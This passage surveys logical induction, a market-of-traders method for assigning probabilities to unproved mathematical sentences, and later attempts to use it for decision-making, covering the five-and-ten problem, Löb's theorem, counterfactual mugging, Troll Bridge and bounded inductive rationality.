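These limits are coherent. Suppose φ and ψ cannot both be true, and their prices approach 20 and 30 cents while the price of "φ or ψ" approaches 60 cents. Once the prices are close to these limits, a trader can sell one share of "φ or ψ" and buy one share each of φ and ψ every day. It keeps about 10 cents a day, and the payouts on its shares cancel out whether φ, ψ or neither is true. If the price of "φ or ψ" approaches 40 cents instead, the trader places the opposite orders, starting after the deductive process has ruled out that both are true. A trader can profit in one of these ways from any limit other than 50 cents, the sum of the limits for φ and ψ.

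Coherence in the limit does not constrain prices at any finite time. The more useful theorems concern the price on day n of the nth sentence in a sequence, which the reasoner usually has not had time to prove or disprove by then.

### Trusting theorems that nobody has proved yet

If a program quickly writes down one sentence φ_n each day, and every sentence is a theorem, then P_n(φ_n), the probability assigned to that sentence on day n, approaches 1. This holds although the proofs may be far too long for anyone to have found them by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues call this provability induction. The program doesn't have to evaluate the sentences, so it can print "the output of prg on input 1,000 is 0" at once, even if the program prg would run for centuries on that input.

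Suppose instead that the day-n price of φ_n kept falling below 90 cents. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait for the proof to appear, and then buy another. Each share turns out to be worth $1, so the trader gains at least 10 cents per purchase and is never down by more than 90 cents. It bets only that the list will keep being right, so it needs no insight into why the sentences are true. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the list to the claims of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who stated many theorems without proof, and the inductor to G. H. Hardy, who tried to verify them. After enough claims had held up, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one before he had a proof.

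A related theorem applies even to sentences that the theory never proves or disproves. Suppose each φ_n costs 50 cents on day n but reaches 80 cents on some later day. A trader can buy it on day n and sell it later for a profit of 30 cents. In the long run, the day-n prices therefore cannot lag behind the prices the market later reaches.

### A slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2

Suppose prg always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes so long that the deductive process doesn't release prg(n) until day 2^n. On day n, the reasoner sets prices for "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2", and at first each costs 20 cents.

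Peano arithmetic may be able to prove from the program's text that prg has no other outputs. The deductive process can then release the statement that exactly one of the three sentences is true long before it releases the output. A trader buys all three shares for a total of 60 cents and waits for this statement. After that, the shares are together worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader has gained 40 cents. It can repeat this without limit, so in a logical inductor the sum of the three prices must approach $1.

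Knowing that the three prices sum to a dollar doesn't determine each price. Suppose prg outputs 0 on half of its inputs, 1 on 30% and 2 on 20%, while a share in each output costs about 33 cents. A trader can buy shares of "prg(n) = 0" and gain 17 cents per share on average. To limit its losses, it buys each new share only after learning what the last one was worth. If no fast program can find a better way to predict the outputs, the prices approach 50, 30 and 20 cents.

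Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if the share of true ones approaches p in every infinite subsequence that a fast program can select, even if the program uses the market's prices. The definition has to cover selection by price because the trader buys only when a share is cheap. If shares happened to be cheap exactly on the days when their sentences were false, the trader would lose money even if its estimate of the overall frequency were right.

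If the outputs do have a simple pattern, the prices must reflect it. For example, if prg outputs 0 on every even input, a trader that buys "prg(n) = 0" only on even days never loses a bet, so on those days the price approaches $1. If finding the pattern takes exponential time, the criterion does not require the prices to follow it.

The same theorem leads to the 10% for digits of pi. Let φ_n be the sentence "the 10^n-th decimal of pi is a 7". If these sentences are pseudorandom with frequency 10%, then P_n(φ_n) approaches 10%, although nobody wrote that number into the criterion or the algorithm. Nobody has proved that they are pseudorandom, so the result is conditional. In 1/7 = 0.142857..., by contrast, the 10th, 100th and 1,000th decimals are all 8, and so is every later 10^n-th decimal. A trader can bet on this without doing the long division, so an inductor's price for an 8 in these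 places approaches $1. The criterion treats the two cases differently, as a good standard must, without assuming that the reasoner can find every pattern.

The guarantee for calibration is limited. Consider the days on which the day's sentence gets a probability of about 30%. If there are infinitely many such days, and the theory proves or disproves all of their sentences, then the share of true sentences so far comes close to 30% again and again. In between, it may move away from 30% if results arrive late, because one unknown fact can affect a long run of predictions before it is known.

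### Doubt that never goes away

If the theory neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the limit of the sentence's price lies strictly between $0 and $1. Suppose the theory does not refute φ, but the price of φ approaches $0. A trader buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. Together the shares cost less than $1. Worlds where φ is true always remain plausible, and in those worlds each share is worth $1, so the trader's possible wealth has no upper bound. The same argument applied to "not φ" rules out a limit of $1.

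Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a minimum that depends on how simple the sentence is. For some positive constant c, every sentence that the theory does not refute satisfies

P_∞(φ) ≥ c · 2^(−K(φ))

where K(φ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ. Each additional bit halves the minimum. Logical inductors can also predict sequences of observations, if the sentences describe those observations and the theory leaves them open. In the limit, they give every finite sequence at least a fixed fraction of the weight that Solomonoff's ideal predictor gives it, and they give some sequences far more.

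A logical inductor can confidently expect each new instance of a rule to hold while always keeping some doubt about the rule itself. Suppose that prg always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this in general. Each statement "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" is still a theorem, because running the program provides a proof. By provability induction, its price on day n approaches $1 as n grows. The claim "for every n, prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" can be neither proved nor refuted, so its price approaches a value strictly between $0 and $1. This is how logical inductors violate Gaifman's condition.

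### When the guarantees take effect

All of these theorems concern what happens as n grows without limit. If someone replaces every price on a logical inductor's first million days with 90 cents, the result is still a logical inductor. If some trader exploited the new market, a copy of that trader with the replaced prices written into its code could place the same orders against the original market from day 1,000,001 onwards. The trades of the first million days make only a finite difference, so this copy would exploit the original market, which is impossible.

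The criterion therefore doesn't determine the price of any single claim today. A reasoner could price the $100 ticket on one digit of pi at $90 or at $10 and still satisfy it. A particular algorithm does produce a definite price, but that price depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders, and early on most sentences are priced at zero because no trader has traded on them yet.

No program can give, for every sentence and every margin of error, a day by which the sentence's price comes within that margin of its limit. If one could, it could also compute the limiting prices to any accuracy, and no program can do this for coherent probabilities over arithmetic.

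Late results can make learning very slow. In the example of prg, a trader that buys its first share of "prg(n) = 0" on day 1 learns the output on day 2. If it buys again after each result, it learns the next outputs on days 4, 16, 65,536 and 2^65,536, the last of which is a number with 19,729 digits. A trader can split its money among more bets, but the total at risk has to stay limited, so the trader still needs results to come in before it can keep betting.

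For the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, we can at least bound the number of mistakes. If trader k's losses stay below b dollars, it is always worth less than 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars. Suppose the trader that buys all three shares on prg for 60 cents is number 50 on the list. Its losses stay below $1, so it is always worth less than about 6.8 quadrillion dollars. Since it gains 40 cents per purchase, it can complete at most about 17 quadrillion purchases. The bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen, and nobody can tell from the prices whether the last one has already happened. Ordinary statistics gives much stronger guarantees. If someone tosses a fair coin 10,000 times, the chance that the share of heads falls outside 48% to 52% is below 1 in 10,000.

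### Are limits of any use to a finite thinker?

Mercier and colleagues object to probabilities that a program reaches only in the limit. They start from two conditions the philosopher Hilary Putnam set for an inductive logic. Its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities should be accessible, because Putnam saw such a logic as the design for a learning machine. They regard computability as the gold standard of accessibility, which a limit-computable probability does not meet. The program may print 70% today and 20% next year, and someone who has to act now cannot use a number she would have only after thinking forever.

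A defender of logical induction can reply that the sequence of prices matters here, not only its limit. A program can compute each day's prices, and provability induction and the theorem about frequencies both constrain the price of the nth sentence on day n. For a claim about a digit of pi, the limit would not help even if it were easy to reach, because it is always 0 or 1, and only the earlier prices can be near 10%.

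Prices that never move fail the criterion, however coherent they are, which further supports this reply. For some sentences s_1, s_2, s_3 and so on, Peano arithmetic rules out no combination of truth values. Affirming or denying each of the first 20 gives about a million combinations, exactly one of which is true. Their prices add up to $1, so at least one costs no more than a millionth of a dollar. A trader works through the whole list, spending up to $1 on one combination each day and selling the shares at the same price the next day. It is never down by more than $1. On the day it buys the cheapest combination, it holds about a million shares, which are worth about a million dollars in some plausible world. With 30 sentences it can reach a billion dollars, and adding more sentences raises this figure without limit. A logical inductor can withstand this trader only because its prices change,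 so the shares may lose value overnight.

The reply succeeds against the view that a computable method offers nothing until it reaches its limit, but it is much weaker for someone with a single ticket to price. The theorems about day-n prices are also about limits, so she can compute a price in finite time but has no assurance that it is good. Even a reasoner who faces an endless supply of similar claims knows only that her prices will eventually be good, not whether they are good yet. Garrabrant and colleagues call their proposal a partial solution and accept that people may disagree about how well it achieves a property that it satisfies only in the limit or with errors that vanish slowly.

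### Running the algorithm

The theory gives little information about speed, and running the algorithm adds little more, because the existing Python implementation works only on very small examples. The user supplies the traders in a chosen order, since going through all possible programs would make even a simple test impractical. In the worked example, a trader buys one share of "Socrates is a man" if the price is clearly below 80 cents, and none if it is clearly above. The search settles on a price of 80 cents, where the trader buys nothing. The price of "Socrates is mortal" makes no difference, because the trader neither trades that sentence nor uses its price.

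The lists of prices, the worlds to check, and the formulas that keep traders within their budgets all grow exponentially with the number of sentences. The example runs two daily updates with hand-picked traders. It confirms that the code can find suitable prices, but it is far too small to show how quickly an inductor would learn the frequency of sevens in pi.

### What a share is worth if nobody can settle the sentence

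If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it never proves or refutes the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent", so no share in that sentence ever pays out. It is therefore unclear what a final price of 70 cents means.

*Should prices sum to $1 for undecidable sentences?* (DaemonicSigil, 2026) describes a game in which a ticket pays $1 to anyone who can present a proof of the sentence on it. The price corresponds to the chance that someone will find a proof. Such tickets can also serve as bounties, since anyone who can prove the sentence profits from buying them for less than $1. If traders know that neither a sentence nor its denial has a proof, both tickets are worthless, so their prices should sum to $0. Requiring a sum of $1 would also undermine some bounties. Someone who wants an open question settled might issue tickets on both answers, but traders could then exchange each pair for $1 without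 proving anything.

*betting on what is un falsifiable and un verifiable* notes that in logical induction, the market maker will always exchange a share of φ and a share of "not φ" together for $1, even if Peano arithmetic does not settle φ. It can do so because exactly one of the two shares is worth $1 in every plausible world, whether or not anyone ever finds out which.

A rational person may not have to value shares this way. The post *thoughts on logical dutch book arguments* points out that if some bets never pay out, only half of the usual argument for adding probabilities works. Suppose φ and ψ cannot both be true and tickets on them cost 60 cents each, while a ticket on "φ or ψ" costs $1. A bookie can sell the agent both single tickets for $1.20 and buy the combined ticket. He keeps 20 cents, because whenever he has to pay on a single ticket, he collects on the combined one. But if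 the single tickets cost 20 and 30 cents, he cannot safely buy them and sell the combined ticket. Someone may prove "φ or ψ" without proving either part, and he would then owe $1 and collect nothing. The two prices must therefore add up to no more than the price of "φ or ψ", but may add up to less. A trader in logical induction can exploit such a gap only because its net worth includes shares that never pay out.

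*Market Logic I* concludes that logical induction provides no independent support for classical logic or the usual laws of probability, because its rules for valuing shares already assume them. The mathematician Sam Eisenstat has formulated a version based on intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every sentence is either true or false. In that version, the prices of a sentence and its denial do not have to add up to $1, but the ordinary laws return when conditioning on the assumption that either the sentence or its denial is true. This criticism has little force for digits of pi, because a computation eventually settles each digit and the ten tickets therefore pay out $1 in total. For undecidable sentences, coherence depends on a choice about how to count wealth, and the criterion gives no reason to prefer that choice to Eisenstat's.

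Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, want bets on such sentences to pay out without a proof. They also criticise logical induction for relying on a fixed theory, which leaves unexplained why anyone should trust Peano arithmetic. They suggest that people would ideally trust a formal theory because it makes a lot of money on the market.

Some claims without a proof are easy to bet on. For "Bob is immortal", a market can pay the holder $1 at once and demand it back if Bob dies. More complicated claims are harder. Paying according to whether a sentence holds among the first t numbers, with t growing over time, fails for "some number is at least as large as every number", which is false but holds for every t. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable scheme makes payments that converge to the truth for all sentences with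 four alternating layers of "there is" and "for every".

Their own solution turns each ticket into a game. If the sentence begins with "there is an x", the holder names finitely many candidates for x. If it begins with "for every x", an opponent names finitely many numbers to test. They continue until they reach a claim that a program can check, and the holder receives $1 if it is true. The price of the ticket is what traders will pay to play. "Peano arithmetic is consistent" amounts to "for every x, x does not encode a proof of a contradiction", so the opponent names numbers that might encode such a proof. If arithmetic is consistent, none of them does, and the holder wins.

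The rules lead to quite different prices. Suppose that Peano arithmetic is consistent and that the traders know this:

| Rule | "Peano arithmetic is consistent" | Its denial | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ticket pays $1 for a proof in Peano arithmetic | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Logical induction, in the limit | Between $0 and $1 | Between $0 and $1 | $1 |
| A ticket pays $1 to the winner of the game | $1 | $0 | $1 |

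For more complicated sentences, the price of the game is no longer just the probability that the sentence is true. Suppose a trader is 90% sure that twin primes run out. The holder of that ticket has to name a number beyond the last pair, and the opponent then looks for a pair above it. A trader who has no idea how large a number to name may pay much less than 90 cents, because he can be right about the sentence and still lose. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh accept that their market does not reward traders for bidding the price up to their own probability. They relate its prices to constructivism, the view in the philosophy of mathematics that proving something exists requires being able to produce it.

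## After 2016: Attempts to make decisions with logical inductors

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences but does not use them to choose actions. Garrabrant and colleagues listed seventeen properties, five of which do not follow from their logical induction criterion. Two of those five concern decisions.

A decision-maker needs to be able to concentrate on the claims that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues saw no obvious way to steer their algorithm towards a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. They imagined a separate program that divides up the computing time, uses a partly trained inductor to predict which facts are likely to bear on the conjecture, and sometimes trains the inductor further. They called this idea purely speculative.

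The other property is giving sensible answers about what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true, which philosophers call a counterpossible supposition. An inductor may handle some of these well for a while. Until the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appears on the list of theorems, the market has to allow for worlds in which the theorem is false, and a long wait gives traders time to make the prices conditional on its being false reasonable. But the conditional probability P(A | B) is the ratio of P(A and B) to P(B). If the theory refutes B, both prices approach 0, and nothing guarantees that their ratio is sensible. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) had already argued in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that reliable decision-making depends on counterpossible suppositions.

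### Talking oneself out of $10

Suppose a program has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill by working out what it would get in each case. Its code determines which bill it takes, just as the definition of pi determines each digit. If it is going to take the $5, then "the program takes the $10" is mathematically false, yet the program must reason about taking the $10 to compare its options. Ordinary logic is little help, because "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. If the program takes the $5, then "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" and "if it takes the $10, it gets a million dollars" are both true.

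Decision theorists call this the five-and-ten problem. In one version, the program looks for a proof of the sentence S: "If the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing." It takes the $5 if Peano arithmetic proves S and the $10 otherwise. This rule seems reasonable, since S looks like a good reason to take the $5.

What the program does follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □φ stand for the sentence "Peano arithmetic proves φ". Löb's theorem states that if Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ. The proof is short if one already has Gödel's theorem that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency:

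1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ, and add not-φ to its axioms.
2. The enlarged theory proves that Peano arithmetic has no proof of φ.
3. Adding not-φ to Peano arithmetic produces a contradiction only if Peano arithmetic proves φ. The enlarged theory can establish this too, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is inconsistent, which means that Peano arithmetic proves φ.

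If S has a proof, the program takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because the program does not take the $10. This reasoning can be carried out in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves □S → S. By Löb's theorem it also proves S, so the program takes the $5. Every statement in this argument is true, yet the program ends up with $5 less than it could have had. No program can finish searching through all proofs, but the result is the same if the search covers only proofs up to a large enough length.

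### Beliefs about actions that never happen

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) showed that the problem remains if the agent uses an inductor's prices instead of proofs. Every day, the agent in his example chooses between taking $5 and taking $10. It compares its expected payoff conditional on each action and takes the one with the higher expected payoff.

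Traders can influence these expectations through conditional bets. If someone bets on what the agent will get from taking the $10, and the agent takes the $5, both sides get their money back. Garrabrant describes an inductor in which a single trader starts with most of the money and uses it to hold the expected payoff of the $5 at $5 and that of the $10 at about $0. The agent then takes the $5 every day. The trader's bets about the $5 are accurate and its bets about the $10 are always canceled, so it loses nothing and can keep doing this forever. Other traders cannot profit from correcting the estimate for the $10, because their bets on it are canceled too. The market still meets the logical induction criterion.

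This is a worst case, since it requires a rich trader that makes unhelpful bets. It is also easy to fix, because Peano arithmetic can quickly prove that taking the $10 pays $10. One can change the inductor so that it assigns probability 1 to sentences as soon as they are proved and its prices respect simple logical relations. The problem is harder when the agent can't find a proof about the payoffs and has to learn from experience.

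A common remedy is exploration, which means sometimes taking an action just to see what happens. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any action that the market gives a probability below a small number ε, such as 1%. The market can't confidently predict that the agent will take the $5, because the agent would then take the $10. Bets about the $10 are now settled on some days, and the rich trader loses money on them. In the long run the agent takes the $10 on all but about 1% of days.

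Exploration is dangerous if one of the actions is disastrous, since an agent that makes thousands of decisions will eventually try it. Garrabrant considers it a more serious problem that an agent can take the same action either because it expects a good result or because its exploration rule requires it, and other people may respond differently depending on the reason.

For example, suppose the agent gets the bill it takes plus a bonus. The bonus is close to $100 if the market assigns a probability of almost 1 to the agent taking the $5, and close to nothing otherwise. An agent that reliably takes the $5 gets about $105. On the rare days when it explores, it takes the $10 and gets about $110, because the market still assigned a high probability to the $5 and the bonus stays the same. The agent learns from these days that the $10 pays $5 more and starts taking it regularly. The market's probabilities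 then adjust, and the agent's payoff falls to about $10. Exploring does not help it return to the $5, because if it takes the $5 on a day when the market assigns a high probability to the $10, it gets only $5.

The Prisoner's Dilemma leads to the same mistake. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose an agent with an inductor plays repeatedly against an opponent of similar power that tries to copy it. The opponent cannot predict when the agent will explore, so an exploratory defection earns the agent $5 instead of $3. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this, and they end up with $1 each.

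### Betting on a digit that one already knows

Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns facts that an agent would do better to ignore. In the thought experiment *counterfactual mugging*, a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a coin. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100 and offers nothing in return. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000, but only to an agent that would have paid the $100 if the digit had been even.

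| Policy | Digit is odd | Digit is even | Average, if each is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Anyone who has not worked out the digit should want to be a person who pays. But once she knows that the digit is even and Omega asks for the money, paying just costs her $100. If she would refuse then, Omega can predict this and would have given her nothing if the digit had been odd.

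Updatelessness means following the policy that looked best before one learned some fact, even after learning it. With a coin flip, the agent can keep its original probabilities, use them to find the best policy, and follow that policy however the coin lands. But an inductor has no suitable original probabilities. Its first prices are mostly poor, and its later prices do not come from conditioning the first ones on the theorems it has seen since. On a day so early that a bet on the digit still costs 50 cents, the market may also lack accurate prices for the arithmetic needed to compare the policies.

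In Garrabrant's formal version, the agent chooses between $5 and $10 after seeing a random bit. If the bit is 1, it also gets a bonus of about $100 if a powerful predictor is confident that the agent would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1, for an average of about $57.50. The agent instead learns to take the $10 every time. When the bit is 0, the prediction doesn't affect its payoff, and when the bit is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done on 0. Exploration doesn't help, even though this predictor can foresee it.

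Garrabrant compares this to poker and to keeping secrets. A person who has nothing to hide may still refuse to answer some questions, so that her refusal gives nothing away when she does have a secret. He also points out that an agent that has not yet seen the bit would want to commit to taking the $5 on 0, so it would prefer to replace its own decision rule. Likewise, if an agent that cannot compute the digit of pi writes a program to deal with Omega, it should make the program pay, even if the program can compute the digit as easily as it adds two and two.

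A contributor to the discussion *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* questions whether the bet on pi makes sense if the agent verifies the digit before deciding. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what she would have done after verifying that it was even, but no correct verification could have had this result. The bet is well defined if she doesn't check, because Omega can then lie to her about the digit. Garrabrant's version avoids the objection by using bits that Peano arithmetic leaves open and assuming that the predictor knows how the agent would react to false ones. For digits of pi, someone would first have to explain what it means to suppose something logically impossible.

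### Troll Bridge

Eisenstat found an example in which logical reasoning keeps an agent from an action that would be safe. Demski's post *Troll Bridge* presents it as a story. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with −10. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent crosses if Peano arithmetic proves that crossing yields 10, and otherwise stays off the bridge.

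Let B be the sentence "If the agent crosses, it gets −10."

1. Suppose that B has a proof and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if Peano arithmetic also proves that crossing pays 10. A crossing cannot pay both 10 and −10, so Peano arithmetic proves that the agent does not cross.
3. Peano arithmetic can also check the proof that crossing pays 10, and can work out from the agent's code that the agent crosses if such a proof exists. It therefore proves that the agent does cross.
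4. So Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

The steps show that if B has a proof, then B is true. Peano arithmetic can prove every fact about programs and proofs that they use, so it proves □B → B. By Löb's theorem, it also proves B. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it has no proof that crossing yields 10, so the agent does not cross.

Demski doesn't blame the agent for staying off the bridge, since it acts only on proofs and cannot prove that its own logic is consistent. But its certainty that the bridge would explode seems wrong, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. Eisenstat had made this point about a similar example, with payoffs of 10, 0 and 5, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The argument starts from the action and infers that the agent's search for a proof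 must have succeeded, although the search causes the action. When people imagine doing something different, they normally hold the causes of the action fixed and look only at its effects, but there is no accepted way to do this in logic.

Eisenstat was replying to Garrabrant, who had conjectured that when a supposition provably leads to two incompatible results, one by a short proof and the other only by a very long one, the result with the short proof is what would really happen. In a version of Eisenstat's example that limits proof length, the strange conclusion has the short proof. Any proof of the sensible conclusion must exceed the limit, since the agent would otherwise have found it and acted on it.

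Demski also adapts the problem to agents that weigh risks. If such an agent is 99% sure that crossing is safe, crossing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, so it seems the agent should cross. But agents that reason about their own actions usually need some protection against the proofs in the five-and-ten problem. A standard protection is the chicken rule, which makes an agent immediately take any action to which it assigns probability 0. The agent then cannot prove that it will avoid an action unless its logic is inconsistent. In Demski's version for these agents, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

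Assume that the agent is certain of everything it can prove. Suppose again that B is provable and that the agent crosses. Its expected payoff from crossing is −10, which is worse than staying off, so only the chicken rule can have made it cross, and the troll blows up the bridge. As before, □B → B is provable, and therefore so is B. The agent gives no weight to a safe crossing. It would stay off even if the explosion reduced its payoff by only a millionth of a point.

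The argument carries over to logical inductors, but less securely. The agent now faces a long series of bridges, and the troll blows up any that the agent crosses in order to explore. Demski says the agent may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, before it finds the proof and stops. Provability induction may explain why. If, from some day on, it is provable for each bridge that crossing leads to an explosion, the market comes to expect the explosions. From then on the agent crosses only to explore, so the troll blows up every bridge it crosses, which seems to confirm its belief.

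*Troll Bridge* states this result without proof. In 2017, Demski had sketched an argument about a related kind of agent but had not checked it in detail. The sketch applies Löb's theorem to statements that hold only for sufficiently large n, which is easy to get wrong.

Readers disagreed about what the example proves. One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane, since an agent of this kind would cross only if its logic had failed. Demski replied with an example from chess. A player who sees a promising queen sacrifice should not reject it because she reasons that only bad players sacrifice their queens, so she would play the following moves badly. The comparison is much stronger against the agent that weighs risks than against the one that needs a proof, because the first could have treated its possible inconsistency as a small risk.

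In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski describes an easy way to get across the bridge, which is to use counterfactuals that do not have to follow from logic. An agent could learn that crossing is safe by crossing many similar bridges, and keep this expectation even when it conflicts with a proof. The agent could also follow proofs less strictly in general, but nobody has given a principled reason for relaxing the rules in just this case.

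### Choosing a policy early

Several researchers tried to repair inductor-based agents in other ways. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes a theory, developed after the agents with exploration, that uses functions called embedders. An embedder takes any agent and returns a decision problem containing that agent. The agent making the decision first looks for embedders that correctly describe its own results in the long run. It then uses them to judge how other agents would do, and copies the agent that does best. This lets it learn what the $10 is worth by considering an imagined agent that takes it.

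However, two embedders that agree about the agent's own results can disagree about everyone else's. Suppose two of these agents play chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and crash unless one swerves. One embedder describes an opponent who knows which agent is driving and swerves for any driver who never swerves. Under this embedder, a driver who never swerves gets the best result. This may be a correct description of the actual game, because the agent is playing against a copy of itself. But if both agents follow it, they crash. According to the writeup, basic questions about the theory's performance are unsettled. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen proposed another agent, which learns from what earlier agents in a series did and from what traders had predicted about them.

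In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski proposed using the same inductor at two stages. On day n, the agent uses the prices from a much earlier day, f(n), to choose a policy, which is a program that reads the prices of day n and outputs an action. If f(n) is log₂ n, for instance, the agent chooses its policy for day 1,000,000 with the prices of day 20. The early market can price sentences about such a distant day because a sentence about day n needs only about log n symbols. Demski also gives the traders exponential time, so that they can reason about sentences of that length, and has the agent explore policies instead of single actions.

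In the bet with Omega, the agent doesn't know the digit early on, and its market gives each outcome a probability of about 50%. Paying therefore has an expected value of about $4,950, compared with $0 for refusing, so the agent adopts the policy of paying. It follows this policy on day n even though it knows the digit by then.

Policy selection also helps against predictors that are slower than the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave behind a visible $1,000. An agent fast enough to simulate the predictor can work out whether the box is full, and then has no reason to leave the $1,000. A predictor that expects this leaves the box empty. If the agent chooses its policy before it can simulate the predictor, and the predictor can follow the computation that selects the policy, the best policy is to leave the $1,000 behind.

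Demski calls the method a dirty trick, because everything depends on the choice of f. If the early day is too late, the market's prices already reflect the digit and the agent refuses to pay. If it is too early, the prices are close to meaningless. *Predictable Exploration* had proposed deciding at the earliest stage where one can decide sensibly, but said it was unclear what "sensibly" means. Using a still earlier market to choose f raises the same problem of how early that market should be. The agent also cannot revise its policy if it later thinks of a better one, unless the policy already allows for this. By Demski's sketch, the agent still stops crossing the troll's bridge, because any early stage that keeps advancing eventually reaches the proof.

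In a later proposal, *UDT1.01: Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*, the early inductor stores its beliefs as an algorithm instead of a table of prices. Its later self can then query the algorithm about bits far beyond those the early inductor had considered, and the algorithm is allowed more time for bits later in the sequence. This time allowance plays much the same role as f. If it is long enough to compute the digit of pi, the agent is no longer ignorant of that digit.

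### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, gave up on assigning payoffs to actions an agent doesn't take. They considered using an inductor to maximise expected utility but rejected the idea because of Garrabrant's first obstacle. Randomising would avoid the obstacle, but they did not think a rational agent should have to randomise.

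One example shows why payoffs for untaken actions cause trouble. An agent can take a certain 1/2, or choose an option that pays 1 if its own program picks the certain 1/2 on this problem, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that always picks the better option cannot exist, because it would know its own choice, and whichever option it chose, the other would pay more.

In their theory, the agent faces one decision after another. In round t it chooses an option, states an estimate e_t of its reward, and then gets a reward r_t between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward h_t. The agent rejects the hypothesis in any round in which h_t is higher than its own estimate. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions:

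1. It does not overestimate. The average of e_t − r_t over the first T rounds must not stay above any positive number as T grows.
2. It covers every hypothesis. If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must have tested the hypothesis by following its recommendations in some rounds, and the sum of r_t − h_t over these test rounds must fall towards minus infinity along the rounds in which it rejects it.

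The second condition removes the five-and-ten problem. If $10 counts as a reward of 1 and $5 as a reward of 1/2, the hypothesis "take the $10 and expect 1" predicts correctly in every test, so its record never falls below 0. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, so its own estimate must be 1 from some round on. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn 1 on average, which requires taking the $10 in almost every round. This agent must test an attractive hypothesis before dismissing it, whereas a trader in Garrabrant's market could call the $10 worthless without ever facing a test.

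The theory also covers bets on pi. Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a fixed amount x_t or the value of the 2^t-th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. If its programs cannot predict these digits, the digit is worth 1/2 on average. Two kinds of hypotheses deliver the reward they promise. One takes the fixed amount and promises x_t, and the others take the digit and promise slightly less than 1/2. The agent must therefore earn on average at least the larger of 1/2 and x_t. If x_t alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, it must average at least 0.55. Always taking the fixed amount gives 0.45 and always taking the digit gives 0.5, so the agent learns to switch between them.

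Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises 1 for taking the $5 loses 1/2 each time it wins and soon cannot afford high bids, whereas one that promises 1 for taking the $10 breaks even and can keep bidding. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance. The total allowance per round shrinks towards 0 on average, but each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit, so a hypothesis that has lost its wealth can eventually bid high again.

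Their main theorems concern speed, rewards and games:

- The agent needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses it considers. Apart from trivial cases, it cannot be as fast as all of them. A hypothesis of the same speed could otherwise compute the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise more, and the agent would never test it.
- If one option guarantees at least L_t in round t, and a fast program can identify the option and the guarantee, the agent earns at least the average of the L_t in the long run. In the example with the certain 1/2, it therefore takes the 1/2 in almost every round.
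- If an option's rewards are unpredictable for programs with limited time but average μ_t, the agent earns at least the average of the μ_t.
- Two such agents that play a game against each other can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives both more than they could guarantee for themselves. Neither can end up with less than that guarantee.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee $1 by defecting, so the last theorem allows both players to cooperate and earn $3 each. It does not imply that they will, because it also allows them to defect together 99% of the time and cooperate together 1% of the time, which earns each player an average of $1.02.

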